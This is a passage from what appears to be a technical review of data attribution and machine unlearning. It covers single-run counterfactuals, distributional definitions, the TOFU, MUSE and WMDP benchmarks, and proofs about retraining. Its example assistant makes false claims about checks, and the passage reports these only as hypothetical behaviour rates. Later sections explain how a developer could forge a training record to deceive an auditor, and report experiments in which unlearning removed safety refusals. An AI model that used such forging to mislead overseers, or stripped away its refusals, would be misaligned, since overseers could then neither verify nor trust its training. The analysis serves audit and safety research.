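Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call the task of predicting such a counterpart "single-model" data attribution. During training, they multiply the loss of each example i by a weight wᵢ, which is 1 to keep the example as it is and 0 to remove its influence. An example with zero weight keeps its place in the shuffled data, so the other examples stay in the same batches.

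Let f(w, s) be some measurement of the model that results from example weights w and random choices s. Write **1** for the list of weights that are all 1, and **1** − **1**_D for the same list with the examples in a set D changed to 0. The effect of removing D from run s is

Δₛ(D) = f(**1** − **1**_D, s) − f(**1**, s).

If f is the behaviour rate, removing D eliminates the behaviour from run s when f(**1**, s) is above τ and f(**1** − **1**_D, s) is not. Both terms have the same s, so only the data differs.

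### How much of the error is chance

Ilyas and Engstrom motivate this definition by showing what goes wrong when s is free to vary. Suppose someone knows the training data but not the random choices, and predicts that the model's behaviour rate will be p. The actual rate F depends on s. Let m be its average over all the values s could take. Since p − F = (p − m) + (m − F), squaring and averaging gives

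E[(p − F)²] = (p − m)² + 2(p − m)·E[m − F] + E[(m − F)²].

The middle term is zero, because F equals m on average. This leaves

E[(p − F)²] = (p − m)² + Var(F).

Ilyas and Engstrom call the first term the reducible error. A better prediction makes it smaller, and predicting the average makes it zero. The second term, the irreducible error, is the variance from chance in training, which is the same for any prediction.

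If the six treated models were everything the recipe could produce, the best single prediction would be their mean, 7%. The variance is about 136, so this prediction would typically be wrong by almost 12 percentage points (the square root of 136), more than the predicted rate itself. Someone who had seen only model A and predicted 1% would add a reducible error of (1 − 7)² = 36, for a total of about 172.

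The variance limits what a developer making a removal claim can infer about one model from a fact about its recipe. The developer could know the exact effect of the source data on the average model and still not know whether A would have made false claims without that data. Learning more about the data would not help, but fixing s does, because it leaves only one possible outcome and so reduces the variance to zero.

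Fixing s does not make training less sensitive, however. Deleting a few documents, whatever is in them, might alter the network as much as the tiny change to one weight did in Summers and Dinneen's experiment. Suppose A's counterpart without the source data had a behaviour rate of 2%. Perhaps A would also have ended up at 2% if the developer had instead deleted the same number of cookery pages. It would still be true that this run, without the source data, would not have produced a model that invents checks, but that would not show that the content of the source data taught A to invent them. To rule out the possibility that deleting other documents would have had the same effect, the developer would need to know what deleting harmless documents does to the same run.

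### Predicting the counterpart without training it

One could find A's counterpart by repeating the whole run without the source data, under exact control of the arithmetic. Ilyas and Engstrom developed a method, MAGIC, that tries to predict the result instead. It calculates how the measurement would respond to a tiny change in each example's weight, taking into account every later step of training. The predicted effect of removing a set D is the sum of these sensitivities over the examples in D, with the sign reversed:

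Δₛ(D) ≈ −Σ_{i in D} ∂f/∂wᵢ, with all the weights at 1.

This is a straight-line approximation. One calculation covers every possible D, but only for one measurement.

The method computes the sensitivities by working backwards from the finished model to the first training step. This requires the model's state at every step, in reverse order, and there are too many states to store. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, solved this by saving some of the states and rerunning the training steps between them, which works only if training is exactly repeatable. In practice, each measurement takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

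Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by deleting random portions of the training data, retraining with everything else fixed, and comparing the actual and predicted losses on test examples. Their score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the method orders the deletions perfectly. With 1% of the data deleted, it was 0.96 for ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, where only fine-tuning data was deleted. Older methods scored 0.25 on the first task and did no better than guessing on the second. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the deletions grew towards 20% of the data, as expected of a straight-line approximation.

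A later test with more seeds got more mixed results. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-9 with ten seeds and found average scores of 0.91 for deletions of 1% and 0.78 for deletions of 5%. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, the scores were above 0.99 at both sizes. To save computation, they also tried measuring combinations of test examples together. With a fifth of the usual calculations, their best method scored only 0.45 on ResNet-9 for deletions of 1%.

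All of this depends on the training being smooth, which means that small changes to the weights of the examples change the sensitivities only slightly. Doubling a small change in an example's weight should then roughly double its effect. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, and Engstrom and colleagues found that these often gave infinite sensitivities, which are useless for prediction. Making the network wider, scaling down its final outputs and moving its normalisation layers all helped, and the smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that training normally for the first few hundred steps was enough to make the rest smooth, though the method then can't account for data used in those steps. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that runs are most sensitive early on.

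Smoothness therefore affects what a developer can find out about an existing model. If A came from an exactly repeatable recipe that wasn't smooth, its counterpart is still well defined, but MAGIC can't predict it, so the developer would have to repeat the run.

The tests also delete a random 1% of the data, which contains only about 1% of the documents on any one subject, whereas a safety filter removes nearly all the documents on its subject. Gunn (2026) points out in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* that success on random deletions may not carry over to removing many closely related examples. Suppose ten documents all teach the same false habit and any one of them is sufficient. Deleting one changes nothing, so each document's sensitivity is near zero, and so is the sum, even though deleting all ten would remove the habit.

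Gunn proposes a method that doesn't assume the effects of individual examples add up. It also uses higher-order terms, which describe how the examples interact, and enough computation can make the prediction error as small as desired. The proof assumes a property called stability, which requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly. So far the evidence for stability comes from a few experiments with a tiny language model.

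These methods also need a measurement that changes smoothly with the model's weights, such as the loss on a particular answer, so they cannot use a count of false claims in sampled responses. The developer could instead measure the probability that A gives one specific false answer, but would have to show that this probability tracks the behaviour rate.

### A claim about a model and a claim about a recipe

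An overseer deciding whether A can stay in service mainly needs A's own behaviour rate. The single-run counterfactual matters when somebody also wants to know what was responsible for the behaviour. Gunn gives the example of an artist whose work was in a model's training data and who later sees the model produce something similar. The artist wants to know whether this model would have produced it without their work, which an average over other models would not settle.

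A developer about to train another model can't rely on A's history alone, because the next run might turn out like C. The same goes for a company that fine-tunes a fresh model for every customer, one of the cases Choi and colleagues discuss. If one run in five fails, one customer in five gets a failed model unless the company checks each one, however good its demonstration model was. Both the developer and the company need to know how often the recipe works on data like theirs. One recipe in the study had no failures in 59 runs on its original task, but 20 of 29 runs failed when the researchers applied the same procedure to dialogue data.

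Evidence can support either kind of claim without supporting the other. The developer in the example can fairly say that fine-tuning removed the behaviour from A, since A went from 40% to 1%, but six runs with a p-value of 0.27 don't support the claim that the recipe reliably removes it. Conversely, 100 further runs might show that the recipe nearly always works, but the intervention still wouldn't have removed anything from D.

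Single-run effects contain more information than the group's mean effect. Averaging Δₛ(D) over seeds gives the difference between the two group means. The same holds for fine-tuning, where the six models' changes of −39, −33, +3, −3, −1 and +1 points average −12, which is the fall from 19% to 7%. So a perfect method for single runs would also give the mean effect, as Ilyas and Engstrom note, but a perfect method for the mean might be wrong about every individual model.

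Suppose A and C had swapped results, so that A ended at 33% and C at 1%. The mean would remain 7%, and one run in six would show the behaviour, as before. The full distribution of rates, which a related approach called distributional data attribution tries to predict, would also be the same. But the deployed model would still make false claims a third of the time.

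## Definitions that compare whole distributions of trained models

Some definitions of removal are designed so that swapping A's result with C's makes no difference. These definitions of distributional removal compare the whole distribution of models that a treatment could produce with the distribution that training without the data could produce. The standard definition of unlearning is one of them.

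### Training as a random draw

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes training as sampling. The dataset D and the rest of the training recipe determine a probability distribution μ_D over final weights, and each training run draws one model from it. For any set S of weight settings, μ_D(S) is the probability that a run on D ends in S. Few people care about the weights themselves, so researchers usually measure a property of each model, such as its behaviour rate, and study the distribution of the results.

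In the invented example, models A to F before treatment are six draws from the distribution of models trained on the full data, and R1 to R6 are six draws from the distribution of models trained without the source documents. On this view, deleting the source documents changes the first distribution into the second, and it does not matter that no R model is A's counterpart.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

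Let Θᵣ be the random model that results from training on the retain set alone, and Θᵤ the random model that results from training on everything and then applying an unlearning method. The method achieves exact unlearning if Θᵤ and Θᵣ have the same distribution, whatever the dataset and the forget set:

Pr[Θᵤ ∈ S] = Pr[Θᵣ ∈ S] for every set S of weight settings.

This does not require a treated model to equal any particular retrained model. Two retrained models don't equal each other either.

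Exact unlearning is hard to achieve. According to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on a research competition, the only known way to do it for models like neural networks is to retrain all or part of the model from scratch. Most researchers therefore use a looser definition, adapted from differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. A method is an (ε, δ)-approximate unlearning method if, for every S,

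Pr[Θᵤ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θᵣ ∈ S] + δ, and

Pr[Θᵣ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θᵤ ∈ S] + δ.

The constant e is 2.718…, and ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. This ε is unrelated to the loss tolerance ε of a Rashomon set. When ε = 0, the factor e^ε is 1. When ε = 0.1, it is about 1.105, so one probability may exceed the other by about a tenth. δ is a small extra allowance, which also covers outcomes that only one of the procedures ever produces. If both ε and δ are zero, unlearning is exact.

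For example, suppose S contains every weight setting whose behaviour rate is above 10%, and one retrained model in six falls in S. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the share of treated models in S can be at most 1.105 × 0.167 + 0.01, or about 19%. By the second inequality, it must be at least (0.167 − 0.01) / 1.105, or about 14%. A treatment after which no model misbehaved would therefore fail the definition, because its results would not resemble those of retraining.

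A guarantee about weights also covers behaviour, because any statement about what a model does on given prompts is true for a particular set of weight settings, and the inequalities hold for every such set.

The definition does not specify how to retrain. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) requires a distribution close to that of "a suitable retraining procedure", and more than one procedure might be suitable. Retraining on less data can keep either the number of training steps or the number of passes through the data the same, but not both. Mlodozeniec and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed. In the invented example, the references were not fine-tuned against false claims. A developer who fine-tunes every model this way might prefer references that were also fine-tuned.

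### Measuring how far a distribution moves

Ilyas and Engstrom used data attribution to predict a single run's counterpart. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use it to predict how a whole distribution changes. Let X be a measurement on a random model trained on the full data, and Y the same measurement on a random model trained without some example z. The distributional influence of z is the difference between the distributions of X and Y, and they propose three ways to measure it:

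- Mean influence is E(X) − E(Y), the change in the average.
- Variance-increase influence is Var(Y) − Var(X), the growth in the spread when z is missing.
- Wasserstein influence is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into another. To compute the Wasserstein-1 distance between two equally large groups of numbers, one sorts both groups, pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on up, and averages the gaps. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use Wasserstein-2, which squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

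Suppose every model from one recipe has a behaviour rate of 7%, while another recipe gives R1 to R6. Both recipes average 7%, so the difference in means is zero, but the Wasserstein-1 distance is 8 points.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues show the same thing with trained networks. They repeatedly trained a model to fit a curve through a set of points and recorded its prediction at one test input. Deleting one point, x₃₀, moved the average prediction the most. Deleting another, x₃₁, moved the average only modestly but made the retrained models' predictions vary far more, and x₃₁ was the most influential point by Wasserstein distance. They also searched MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, for training examples whose removal would reduce the variance of a measurement with little effect on its mean. When they retrained without those examples, the variance fell as predicted.

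Someone who compared only averages would have rated x₃₁ as fairly unimportant. Similarly, a safety filter could barely change the average behaviour rate and still make the next run's result much harder to predict.

A further test suggests that the deletions that most change the mean are often not the ones that most change the variance. The researchers used two small networks, one trained on MNIST and one that predicted a property of concrete. For each network, they made 20 separate deletions of a random tenth of the data and trained 50 models after each. They then ranked the deletions by their effect on the mean, by their effect on the variance, and by Wasserstein distance. The top tenths of the mean and variance rankings overlapped by 8% for concrete and 11% for MNIST, about what two unrelated rankings would give. The top tenths of the mean and Wasserstein rankings overlapped by 47% and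 54%, respectively. These figures are rough because the top tenth of 20 deletions is only two.

Retraining 50 times for every deletion is feasible only for small networks. The researchers' alternative resembles MAGIC. For a finished model with weights θ, trained on N examples, they calculate a response r, which measures how the final weights would shift if training gave one example less weight. They then treat θ + r/N as an approximate draw from the distribution of models trained without that example, and repeat this for many models. A shifted model doesn't have to match the result of repeating its own run without the example, as long as the shifted models together have the right distribution.

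The researchers also prove that, after long training and under several technical conditions, r approaches the value given by influence functions, an older formula that uses the curvature of the loss at the final weights and takes less compute. A part of r may remain along directions in which the loss is flat. However, in their comparison of methods, only the full calculation through every training step predicted changes in variance well, so influence functions are least reliable for these changes, which mean-based attribution misses.

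Small effects also take many training runs to detect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that deleting a single training example has an effect, but it is tiny compared with the differences between seeds. As they increased the number of seeds into the hundreds, the correlation between the average effects predicted by attribution methods and the actual ones approached 90%. Earlier researchers had concluded that these methods could not predict the effect of deleting a single example.

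### The invented runs as two distributions

Sorting the behaviour rates of the treated models and of the references gives the following pairs.

| | Lowest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated models (%) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 33 | 7 |
| References R1 to R6 (%) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 31 | 7 |
| Gap (points) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 4 points, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is 4/6, or 0.67 points. Before treatment it was 12 points. If the developer had decided in advance to accept a distance of up to 1 point, the influence of the source data on the behaviour rate would count as removed. One of the six treated models still makes false claims about a third of the time, but so does one of the six models that never saw the source data.

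Suppose the intervention had also worked on C and brought its rate down to 1%. The recipe would be safer, with no bad models among the six, but it would count as worse unlearning because the distance from the references would rise to 5.33 points.

The (ε, δ) definition can be stricter than the Wasserstein distance. Suppose the two procedures could produce only the six treated models and the six references. A rate of 33% would then have probability 1/6 after treatment and 0 after retraining. Any multiple of 0 is 0, so δ would have to be at least 1/6 whatever the value of ε. The definition does not take into account that 33% is close to 31%. If one records only whether the behaviour is present, both probabilities are 1/6 and the distributions match exactly.

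Six runs per group are also far too few to establish a match. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two samples, measures the largest difference between the shares of each sample that fall at or below the same value. For the treated models and the references, that difference is 1/6, which is no evidence that the groups differ. But the test doesn't distinguish the untreated models from the references either. Their largest difference is 3/6, with a p-value of about 0.47, although the untreated models have a mean of 19% and the references 7%.

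### What "unlearning" should mean

In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yoon and colleagues propose using the word "unlearning" only for methods that match a retrained reference. For other methods, they suggest words such as suppression, editing or alignment.

Their main reason is that a precise forget set gives a target that doesn't depend on anyone's policy. With a target like "forget harmful behaviour", someone has to decide whether a model that must not help with bombs may still explain the relevant chemistry. Even the scope of a single fact is unclear. For example, it isn't obvious whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital.

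Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model may not be what people want. It may still answer the forbidden questions using what it learned from the retain set, or make things up where it lacks evidence. They don't see this as an objection, because unlearning is a claim about the influence of data, not the quality of answers. If an application needs stricter behaviour than retraining would give, its developers are designing a policy and should judge the result by that policy. If retraining a reference model isn't feasible, researchers should name a stand-in, such as the last checkpoint before the forget set entered training, or describe their aim differently.

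Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) take the opposing view in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*. They prefer a model that trained on a person's data but has a certified limit on revealing private facts about them to a model that never trained on the data but might still reveal such facts. The corresponding view for safety is that the behaviour has to be absent, whatever retraining would have produced.

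Their best evidence is that clean training data does not ensure clean output. They prompted an image generator trained on openly licensed pictures, and it drew SpongeBob SquarePants. They also retrained an image classifier without certain images, and its accuracy on those images fell from 84% to 33%. However, when the classifier could give a set of likely labels instead of one, the sets contained the right label almost as often as before.

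Alkhatib and colleagues would replace the retrained reference with two requirements on the treated model's outputs. A grading rule admits or rejects each output. The model's outputs must be admitted with probability at least 1 − α on inputs of the kind to be retained, and rejected with probability at least β on inputs of the kind to be forgotten. In the classifier case, an output is a set of labels, and it is admitted if it contains the right one. For the invented assistant, the second requirement could be that it avoids false claims at least 95% of the time. Models A, B, D, E and F would pass. C and R6 would fail, even though no source document ever influenced R6.

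One of their arguments against retrained references is a good reason not to measure unlearning by the distance between two sets of weights, but it does not count against the (ε, δ) definition. They flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers, which changed the weights by at most 2% overall but changed between 24% and 99% of the top predictions. Two models can therefore have similar weights and behave very differently. The (ε, δ) definition compares probabilities instead, and its guarantee extends to behaviour.

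Output control has a weakness too, because developers would certify it on a sample of inputs and the certificate normally holds only for inputs of the same kind. Alkhatib and colleagues concede that people who deliberately probe a model for forgotten material can violate this condition, though they expect statistical methods for data whose distribution shifts to manage the problem. Jailbreaks are this kind of probing, so the concession matters for safety teams. Alkhatib and colleagues also concede that data-protection law may require a company not to use someone's data at all, which no test of outputs can establish.

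A third proposal keeps a retrained reference but deletes more from its training data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" for matching a model retrained on the dataset D without the listed examples, the forget set S. It would reserve "unlearning" for matching a model trained on D without S_full, the set of all examples of the behaviour in D, listed or not.

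Untraining the listed examples and unlearning the behaviour can call for very different treatments. If the examples are typical and the model never memorised them, a model retrained without them would behave much the same, so the right way to untrain them is to leave the model alone. Unlearning the behaviour would still require changing the model substantially.

Model R6 may have misbehaved because documents outside the source data also contained false claims about checks. If the developer found and deleted those documents too, and no new reference then misbehaved, C would fail at unlearning in Triantafillou and colleagues' preferred sense, although it passes as untraining. But the other five references trained on the same documents as R6 and behaved well, so chance also matters, and the new references might still include a bad one. The proposal also assumes that someone can identify which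 examples belong to S_full. Triantafillou and colleagues admit that this is often impractical, and that some general abilities come from so many different examples that no natural subset exists.

### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP compare

Three widely used benchmarks for unlearning in language models differ in whether they have a retrained reference and in what they do with it.

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, so that no pretrained model could already know them. They fine-tune a model on all 200, then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors with an unlearning method. The reference is a copy of the same pretrained model, fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. Retraining takes little compute because the data to be forgotten is used only in fine-tuning.

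For each question about a forgotten author, they calculate a truth ratio:

truth ratio = (average probability of several wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded right answer).

TOFU divides the probability a model gives to wrong answers by the probability it gives to the correct one, adjusting each for the length of the answer. A ratio near 0 means that the model strongly favours the truth. TOFU calculates this ratio for every forget-set question on both the treated model and the reference, then compares the two sets of ratios with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The p-value is the score, called forget quality, and a high value counts as good forgetting. On the smallest forget set, none of the four baseline methods reached 0.05. On the larger ones, the models that scored well had become unusable.

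A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and a test with fewer questions is more likely to miss one. Two authors provide 40 questions and 20 authors provide 400, so the same p-value is weaker evidence of a match for two authors than for 20.

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found a more serious problem, which is that a model's forget quality can improve while the model still repeats forget-set answers word for word. They report forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is ideal. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, improved one such model's score from −20.73 to −5.03. When they calculated the score from the original answers instead of the reworded ones, it fell to −31.05.

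Their alternative, called FADE, has no fixed answers. For each question, they sample 100 answers from the treated model and 100 from the reference, then check how likely each model finds the other's answers. If pᵤ and pᵣ are the probabilities that the treated model and the reference give to an answer x,

FADE = E[log(pᵣ(x)/pᵤ(x))] for answers x from the reference + E[log(pᵤ(x)/pᵣ(x))] for answers x from the treated model.

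FADE is the KL divergence between two models, taken in both directions, and it is zero when they answer alike. Because retrained models also differ from each other, Cho and colleagues calculate FADE between references trained with three different seeds and use the result as the practical target. None of the five methods they tried on TOFU reached it, and two moved further away as treatment went on. For image generators that had to forget the style of Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh, references from different seeds scored between 0.27 and 1.92 against each other. The untreated models scored 84 to 108 against the references. Every treated model was further from the references than its untreated version, with scores from 149 to 342.

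When asked about the profession of an invented author's father, a model that never saw the answer makes an ordinary guess, such as dermatologist or videographer. Reference models trained with other seeds also assign most of these guesses a fairly high probability. When treated models were sampled, they repeated one word, produced gibberish or answered that they didn't know. These outputs don't resemble the guesses of a model that never saw the answer, though some of them might be fine for safety.

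FADE only partly tests distributional removal, because it compares the answers that one treated model and one reference might give, whereas the (ε, δ) definition compares the models that two procedures might produce. If the developer of the invented assistant picked one treated model and one reference at random, there would be a 10 in 36 chance that their behaviour rates differed by at least 28 points, even though the two groups nearly match. The references from other seeds help, but three seeds would often miss a model like R6.

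Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, use real text, namely BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and judge unlearning by six criteria. For privacy, they compare the treated model with a retrained one. They try to tell forgotten texts from texts the model never saw, using how well the model predicts them, and measure success by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The privacy score is

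(AUC for the treated model − AUC for the retrained model) / AUC for the retrained model.

The ideal is zero, so forgetting too much and forgetting too little both count as failures. An unnaturally high loss on a text also reveals that someone tried to erase it. Only one of eight methods avoided severe leakage.

For two of the other criteria, Lee and colleagues measure how closely a model's continuations and answers overlap with the forgotten text. Less overlap always counts as better, even though a retrained model would not necessarily score lowest. In the Harry Potter task, the retain set is pages from a fan encyclopedia about the books, so a model trained only on those pages could presumably answer some of the questions. A method that makes the model refuse every question would then score better than retraining.

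*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) judges a method by a model's test accuracy rather than by comparison with retrained models. Its 4,157 multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A method succeeds if accuracy falls towards 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, while the model keeps its general ability. The paper's own method lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply.

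A model trained without the hazardous papers might well still have had that introductory knowledge, and so could have scored above 25% on some of the questions. If a retrained model is the standard, a fall to chance could therefore be too much forgetting. But Li and colleagues want to keep dangerous knowledge from malicious users, and a retrained model's score doesn't matter for that purpose. Yoon and colleagues would call this aim capability suppression, while Alkhatib and colleagues would see it as the right kind of goal.

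### The verdicts side by side

The table applies each definition to the same invented runs, with a 10% threshold for counting the behaviour as present. The six runs in each group stand for everything the procedure could produce, except in the rows about model A.

| Definition | Result in the invented example | Removed? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Rashomon removal, loss tolerance 0.01 | Highest rate in the set is 3% | Yes |
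| Strong Rashomon removal, loss tolerance 0.02 | The set includes C, at 33% | No |
| Weak Rashomon removal | Several good models are below 10% | Yes |
| Mean removal | Average falls from 19% to 7% | Yes |
| Share removal | Affected runs fall from 3 in 6 to 1 in 6 | Yes |
| Every-run removal | C still shows the behaviour | No |
| Single-run effect of fine-tuning on A | Rate falls from 40% to 1% | Yes |
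| Single-run effect of the source data on A | Nobody has trained A's counterpart | Unknown |
| Exact unlearning, judged on behaviour rates | 33% occurs only after treatment, 31% only after retraining | No |
| Distributional removal, Wasserstein-1 tolerance of 1 point | Distance from the references is 0.67 points | Yes |
| Output control for A, at most 5% false claims | Rate is 1% | Yes |

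## What proofs show about matching a retrained model

Researchers have proved several limits on comparing a treated model with one retrained without the forget set. Some concern what an outsider can learn from a model's weights, and others concern which methods can reach the retrained model. Nearly all the proofs use models far simpler than an AI assistant.

### How a developer could forge a training record

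In each training step, the software takes a small batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Different batches can produce the same average change. In a network with a single weight, a batch with changes of 3 and 5 moves the weight by 4, and so does a batch with changes of 2 and 6. Someone who sees only the weight before and after the step can't tell which batch the developer used.

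Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show how a developer could exploit this. Suppose an overseer asks for a record of model A's training, including every checkpoint and the batch that led to the next one. The overseer repeats each step and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the recorded checkpoints, since rounding makes some error unavoidable. A dishonest developer could keep the real checkpoints but replace every batch that contained a source document with one that contained none and gave almost the same update. A would then appear to have reached its actual weights without the source data, although nobody had retrained anything. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

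They prove that suitable replacement batches exist if the original and replacement examples are independent draws from the same distribution. At a given checkpoint, let μ be the average update from one example and σ² its variance, summed over all the weights. The average over a batch of b examples has variance σ²/b, so by Chebyshev's inequality

Pr[a batch's update is at least r away from μ] ≤ σ²/(br²).

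If two batches both give updates within r of μ, those updates are within 2r of each other. If σ² = 1, r = 0.1 and b = 10,000, the bound is 0.01, so each batch has at most a 1% chance of giving an update farther than r from μ, and two independent batches give updates within 0.2 of each other at least 98% of the time. This probability approaches 1 as b grows. For records of limited length, so does the probability that the updates are this close at every step.

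The assumption about the distribution matters for safety because it fits the source data less well than it fits a request to delete one ordinary photograph from a large collection. The retain set may contain few documents like those in the source data.

Thudi and colleagues also tried forging on a small network that reads handwritten digits. For each training step that had used a chosen image, they sampled random batches without that image and kept the best substitute for the original batch. With 1,000 images per batch, the resulting weights were only about 10⁻⁶ away from the real ones.

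They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, not of the weights. Some researchers had counted a model as unlearned if training without the forget set could have produced its weights. By that standard, a developer with a forging method can claim success without changing the model.

The (ε, δ) definition is harder to satisfy in this way because it compares probabilities. Training with the forget set and training without it might both be able to produce A's weights, but with very different probabilities. Thudi and colleagues reply that a developer could adjust how often training picks each batch until the probabilities match too. But that would be a different training procedure from the one in the original comparison. Inspecting A alone also can't show whether the (ε, δ) definition is satisfied.

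### Whether forging works in practice

*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which forging a training step is provably impossible, and an overseer can check them on a real checkpoint. The conditions held at every checkpoint in its experiments, including some that earlier methods had counted as forgeable. The results disagree because Thudi and colleagues' definition of forgery allows a small error at each step, while the later proof concerns exact forgery.

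Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that an overseer can insist on zero error only with the original hardware and software. They therefore measured how much honest repetitions of a training step differ and compared this with the errors from forging. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, repetitions on the same type of chip differed by at most 10⁻⁶. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times as large as the largest honest ones, or 100 times in a less precise number format, so an overseer who knew the normal error would catch the forgery.

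Replacing one example in a large batch is easier. The resulting errors ranged from about the size of those in a genuine record to nearly 100,000 times as large, depending on the example, the number format and the stage of training. So a developer hiding a single document has a better chance of going undetected than one hiding a large body of source data. The tolerance is also difficult to set. Errors between two types of chip reached 10⁻⁶, so an overseer who allowed only the 10⁻⁸ error typical of one chip could reject a genuine record from the other.

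Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that the data points that can forge a given update make up a tiny part of all possible data. For linear regression and one-layer networks, their volume shrinks at least in proportion to the permitted error. A forger would therefore need unusual data, which an overseer might detect with statistical tests. This result and the earlier theorem can both hold because Thudi and colleagues fix the error and let the batches grow, whereas Dixit and colleagues let the error shrink. Which result matters more in an audit depends on the batch size and the error that the overseer accepts.

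One way to avoid the problem is to verify the procedure itself. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes doing this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a developer prove it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data.

Forging affects only the evidence for the data claim that a developer can give an outsider. It doesn't change what happened in A's training run or A's behaviour rate of 1%.

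### Why the order of training matters

Even an honest developer may be unable to reach the retrained model. The most practical unlearning methods for large language models are "local", meaning they use only gradients calculated on the forget set. A gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, ask whether a local method can make models trained on the same data in different orders match the same retrained model.

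Their proof concerns linear regression with more weights than data points, so that many settings of the weights fit the data. There are two training stages, with datasets A and B (not the models A and B of the invented example). Each stage chooses the weights θ that minimise

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²,

where X contains the inputs, y the correct outputs and θ_prev the weights from the previous stage. The first term rewards fitting the current data, and the second keeps the weights near their previous values. Starting from zero, training on A and then B gives θ_AB, and the reverse order gives θ_BA. If the data come from continuous distributions, these differ with probability 1.

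Both models then go through gradient ascent on k forget-set examples (X_U, y_U). With step size η, each step is

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + (2η/k)·X_Uᵀ(X_U θ_{t−1} − y_U).

The correct outputs y_U are the same for both models, so they cancel when one update is subtracted from the other. Let Δ_t be the difference between the two models' weights after t steps. Then

Δ_t = (I + M)Δ_{t−1}, where M = (2η/k)·X_UᵀX_U,

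and so Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ_0. The difference grows in the directions that the forget set covers and stays the same in all others.

This happens because ascent pushes a model away from the correct answer in proportion to its current error, so the model with the larger error gets the larger push. For example, with a single weight and M = 0.2, if the correct answer is 1 and the models predict 2.0 and 2.1, their errors are 1.0 and 1.1. One step moves the predictions to 2.2 and 2.32, which widens the gap from 0.1 to 0.12, a factor of 1.2. After 20 steps the gap is 0.1 × 1.2²⁰, or about 3.8.

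By the triangle inequality, if both models were within a distance r of the retrained model, they would be at most 2r apart. They are 3.8 apart, so at least one of them is 1.9 or more from the retrained model, wherever that model is. The full theorem applies the same reasoning to predictions on a test set. After enough steps, the mean squared gap is at least a constant times (1 + ρ)^(2t), where ρ is an average growth rate for the part of the initial difference that the forget set covers.

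### The language-model experiments

Yu and colleagues then looked for the effect in five Llama and Qwen base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on four datasets in turn: general instructions, the invented authors from TOFU, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They kept the first three in the same order and put the refusals first, second, third or last. They then unlearned the refusals by gradient ascent or one of two gentler local methods, NPO and SimNPO.

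Unlearning changed the models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With gradient ascent, this change differed by 24 percentage points between orderings of the 13-billion-parameter Llama model, by 28 points for the largest Qwen model, and by only 12 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the refusals had come last in training. In the 8-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of refusal phrases by 14.9 when the refusals had come first and by 2.9 when they had come last. Most of these results come from single runs, though the researchers repeated the smallest Qwen experiment with four seeds.

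The data to be unlearned were safety refusals, so successful unlearning made these models less safe. The algebra doesn't depend on which data are unlearned, but the experiments don't directly show what happens when a developer tries to remove a harmful behaviour.

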